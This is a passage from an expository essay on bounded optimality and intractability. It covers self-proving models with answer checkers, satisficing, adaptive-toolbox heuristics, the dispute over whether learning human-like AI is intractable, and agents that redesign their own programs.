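| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the second row, about 38% of all answers were right but unproved, and a user can't tell these from wrong answers. Reinforcement learning closed about half of the gap between right answers and proved ones without further examples, but it needed millions of training steps and a model that already produced some acceptable proofs.

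A proof about one answer implies nothing about the next, but a designer can still use such proofs to guarantee a property of the whole program. To do this, the designer has the program act only on answers that the checker accepts and otherwise take a safe default action. An agent that computed greatest common divisors this way would never act on a wrong one. However, it might take the default action far too often, and producing and checking the proofs would delay every action.

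The two percentages depend on the environment, but soundness does not. If users start asking about much larger numbers, the model may prove far fewer than 96% of its answers, but the checker will still reject every wrong one. Soundness doesn't guarantee that the agent is solving the right problem. A checker might confirm that a route is the shortest on a map even though one of the roads has closed since the map was made.

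Many questions also have no exact checker. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models depend on hand-written checkers, and later work has studied trained ones. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) aims for a learned checker that accepts no false argument on most problems from a given distribution. This guarantee covers every argument a prover might produce for those problems, but it depends on which problems arise. Such a checker is hard to train partly because its feedback affects which arguments it sees next, as *Verify to Amplify* (2026) explains.

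Even this weaker guarantee may not hold when the checker is an off-the-shelf language model. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that such a checker may reject sound arguments or accept flawed ones when the subject is near the limit of its competence. It therefore doesn't claim formal soundness, and tests only whether the checker's verdicts tend to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

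## Whether a hard search undermines the standard

Russell and Subramanian rejected perfect rationality because no program can achieve it outside trivial environments. A critic could reply that bounded optimality only moves the impossible computation from the agent, which no longer has to find the best move in time, to its designer, who has to find the best of 2^(2^26) programs. If nobody can find or recognize that program, it isn't obvious what the standard is for.

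### Deciding how to decide

Russell and Subramanian mention an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a philosophy department needs a procedure for admitting PhD students. Suppose reading every application carefully would take too long. The professors could meet to decide how much to read, but the meeting also takes time, so they would first have to decide how long it should last. Each further decision about how to decide would take time too.

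Good's type II rationality leads to the same regress, and Russell and Subramanian claim that the only way out is to consider the design of the whole program. In the example, the department would adopt a standing procedure and judge it by its results over many years. Time lost in meetings already counts against those results, so there are no further losses to weigh at a higher level.

Bounded optimality stops the regress inside the agent, but the designer also has limited time and has to decide whether to search for another month. Under the same definition, the designer has a best program too, which exists for the same reason as the agent's, but the designer doesn't know that program either. Bounded optimality therefore gives "the best design" a clear meaning without giving the designer a way to justify stopping the search.

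### Checking that a solution is the best can spoil it

*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013), first presented in 1988, counts the effort of finding a solution as part of the solution's quality. In one example, a general who needs a battle plan has two colonels. One can produce a brilliant and safe plan in three days, and the other can produce a somewhat risky one in under three hours. If both plans already existed, the general would almost certainly take the first. But the general has to choose a colonel before either plan exists, and if time is short enough, the second colonel is the better choice.

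Hansson and Mayer argue that no agent can guarantee the best solution in this sense. Their first example is a robot that has eight hours a day to deliver packages in an office building. Verifying that no better route exists takes exponential time, so in a large enough building it takes more than eight hours.

The second case is an agent that has unlimited time but prefers to use less of it. Suppose the best solution is a path of 10 moves. The agent has to generate at least the 10 positions along that path. If it also generates an eleventh position to look for a shorter path, its solution is no longer the best, because a search that went straight along the path would have found it by generating only 10. But if the agent generates only those 10 positions, it can't rule out a shorter path.

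The first argument assumes that verification takes exponential time, but Russell and Subramanian's dynamic program for the mail sorter is an exception. The second doesn't need that assumption, but it compares the agent with a search that got lucky on one problem. A bounded-optimal program has to do well on average over a class of environments, and a program that always follows the same path would fail in most of them. The designer's checking also doesn't appear in V, so proving that the mail sorter's sequence is optimal doesn't lower its value.

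The argument does apply to a designer who wants the best result after subtracting the resources spent on design. A luckier designer would have picked the same program without spending time on the proof. Hansson and Mayer respond by keeping the goal of maximizing expected utility and dropping the guarantee. Their agent estimates the likely outcomes after a limited search, makes a move, and uses what it observes to choose the next one.

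### Evolution as the designer

Nobody designed the human mind, so perhaps evolution or learning can find good programs that a designer can't. Some psychologists describe the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics that work well in particular environments. According to *More Thumbs Than Rules*, the toolbox also includes the heuristics' building blocks, such as rules for when to stop searching, and the capacities they draw on, such as recognition memory. Some such heuristics predict heart attacks about as well as complex medical procedures. On a strictly adaptationist account, the heuristics would be gradual refinements of older ones.

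In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Patricia Rich, Iris van Rooij and colleagues prove that fitting a toolbox to an environment is intractable. They also show that several proposals for making the problem easier fail. Finding a good toolbox remains infeasible even under the conditions in which one would work well, and even if the toolbox evolves along with the environment. A theorist therefore can't just assume that evolution or learning has produced a well-adapted toolbox.

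A simplified problem with only one heuristic shows how this difficulty can arise. The input is a number k and a list of situations, each described by which of n cues are present and which actions are satisfactory. The task is to decide whether some heuristic that checks at most k cues in any situation selects a satisfactory action in every situation on the list.

This problem is NP-complete. Suppose an animal should stay where it is when no cue is present and flee in every other situation on the list. When no cue is present, the heuristic checks up to k cues, finds none of them and stays. It will also stay in any other situation where those same cues are absent, so it works only if every dangerous situation includes at least one of them. Deciding whether there is a set of k cues that includes at least one from each dangerous situation is the hitting set problem, a standard NP-complete problem.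 With 100 cues and k = 20, there are about 5 × 10^20 sets to choose from.

Some cognitive scientists argue that the intractability of a rational model is a pseudoproblem, because people only behave as if they were doing its calculations. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) reply in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* that this depends on what "as if" means. An organism that quickly gave the right response in every case would itself be a fast method for solving the problem, whatever went on inside it.

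The "as if" defence works better for bounded optimality, because an agent never has to do the calculation that selects its program. But some process has to produce the program. A computer can simulate mutation and selection, so if evolution could reliably solve an NP-hard problem in a reasonable number of generations, a computer could solve it quickly too.

However, a hardness proof of this kind rules out only a process that succeeds in every environment. Humans evolved in particular environments, and the proof doesn't show that those were among the hard ones.

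### Learning to behave like a human

The same distinction is central to a recent dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that building a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and free use of any learning method, present or future. They argue that if the task is intractable for her, it is at least as hard for real engineers.

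Dr. Ingenia receives a number K and a way to draw samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. With probability at least δ(n), she must find a program A, at most K symbols long, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all behaviours, B_s contains those a human might show in situation s, and n is the maximum length of a situation's description. Both δ and ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. This requirement is lenient, because A only has to do slightly better than chance. If 5 of 100 behaviours are human-like in every situation, A has to succeed slightly more than 5% of the time.

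The proof uses Hirahara's result that it is NP-hard to tell whether some short, fast program gets every example right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for building a program from examples of human behaviour. One could give it Hirahara's examples instead and test the resulting program on new ones. If repeated attempts produced a program that clearly beat a coin flip, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. The method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

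In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof requires a method that works for every distribution a fast program can sample from. Human behaviour is only one distribution, and it is highly structured. A model of human chess moves, for example, must reflect the rules of chess. The mathematics of the proof would stay the same if "human-like behaviour" were replaced with "deciding whether an image's average brightness is below 128", which is easy to learn. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete, when formulas with only two literals per clause are easy.

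The objection also defeats the claim about real engineers. Perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than theirs, but having to cope with every distribution may make it harder.

Guerzhoy considers whether a narrower proof could succeed. People can follow algorithms, including ones that encrypt messages, so some human behaviour might be impossible to learn from examples. But nobody would expect a learner to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, and failure would reveal little about human-like intelligence. Learning may become much easier if the data include the steps that people write down, or code for the algorithms they follow. A proof would also have to account for learning methods suited to a particular kind of data, such as convolutional neural networks for images.

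Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some algorithm generates human behaviour. If that algorithm fits within the length limit K, a method that ignores the data and prints the algorithm solves the problem for human behaviour, just as printing a fixed string does for a single chess computer. An engineer who doesn't know the algorithm can't write this method, but its existence means that a hardness proof has to cover a family of distributions, not human behaviour alone. Anyone who offers such a proof then has to explain why an engineer's method should need to work for the whole family.

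Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human-like behaviour is infeasible. Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), he adds an argument from evolution. If producing organisms that use language is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth.

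The argument from evolution is weaker. Intractability is a property of a family of problems, and evolution had to succeed only once, over billions of years. A family of problems can be hard even if one of them has been solved, and a single success doesn't show how much luck was involved.

### Using a standard that nobody can meet

Finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is NP-hard, but a delivery company can still prefer a 900-kilometre route to a 1,000-kilometre one. Similarly, a designer can compare two agent programs by estimating V for each, without knowing l_opt. The definition specifies the quantity being compared, which accounts for any value lost by thinking too long.

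Theorists can sometimes prove properties of bounded-optimal programs without finding the programs for any particular machine. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman about the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players know the number of rounds. Players without limits always defect in equilibrium. But an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a finite automaton whose number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. In the simplest case, a player with too few states to count the rounds can't single out the last one, where the usual argument for defecting begins.

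Spreading the work of design over many uses is a more limited answer. The search for the best four-state controller in the largest maze took less than six hours, which is under 22 seconds per robot if a thousand robots use the controller. But if a search takes 2^100 steps and a billion agents use the result, each agent's share is still about 10^21 steps, or roughly 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

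A designer can also hope that the actual environment is easier than the worst case. Guerzhoy argues that this may be true of human behaviour. The hope is often justified, since existing algorithms do well on many POMDPs despite the hardness proofs for agents with limited memory, but the designer has to try an algorithm to find out whether it does well.

In resource-rational analysis, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's approach to explaining human thought, a researcher works out which mental strategy would make the best use of limited time and memory, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumed limits if the two don't match. The approach requires only that evolution and learning push people towards the optimum, not that people reach it. Russell and Subramanian likewise expected research to focus more on whether programs converge to the optimum than on the optimum itself.

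The toolbox result remains a problem for this approach. Gradual improvement can also get stuck at a poor local optimum. If that has happened to people, the best strategy may not predict their behavior well.

### When the agent redesigns itself

Some of these answers fail if the agent has to search for a better program while it acts. The time spent searching then counts against the agent, which can recover it only through the decisions it makes before it needs another redesign. Suppose a redesign takes an hour and saves one second per decision. The agent recovers the hour after 3,600 decisions. If the environment changes every 1,000 decisions and makes the new program obsolete, the agent loses time with every redesign.

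Russell and Subramanian point out that an agent's learning may affect which situations it meets later, and that little is known about learning in such cases. A designer who finds the search easy in the current environment therefore can't assume it will stay easy after the agent's behaviour changes.

V still ranks agents that redesign themselves, but the ranking doesn't help an agent decide whether to search for another minute. Making that decision perfectly is a metareasoning problem, which can take longer to solve than the search itself. Hansson and Mayer's argument now applies to the agent directly, since it has to spend its own computing time on any proof that its new program is the best.

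An agent can still improve gradually, because it can adopt a better program without knowing whether it is the best. Testing each change takes computing time, and the agent needs a rule for when to stop. The designer can set that rule in advance, for example by letting the agent use at most 1% of its computing time for redesign. A search that never finds anything then wastes no more than 1%, although a bad change that passes the tests could do far more harm. Choosing the best limit for a given environment is itself part of the search for l_opt.
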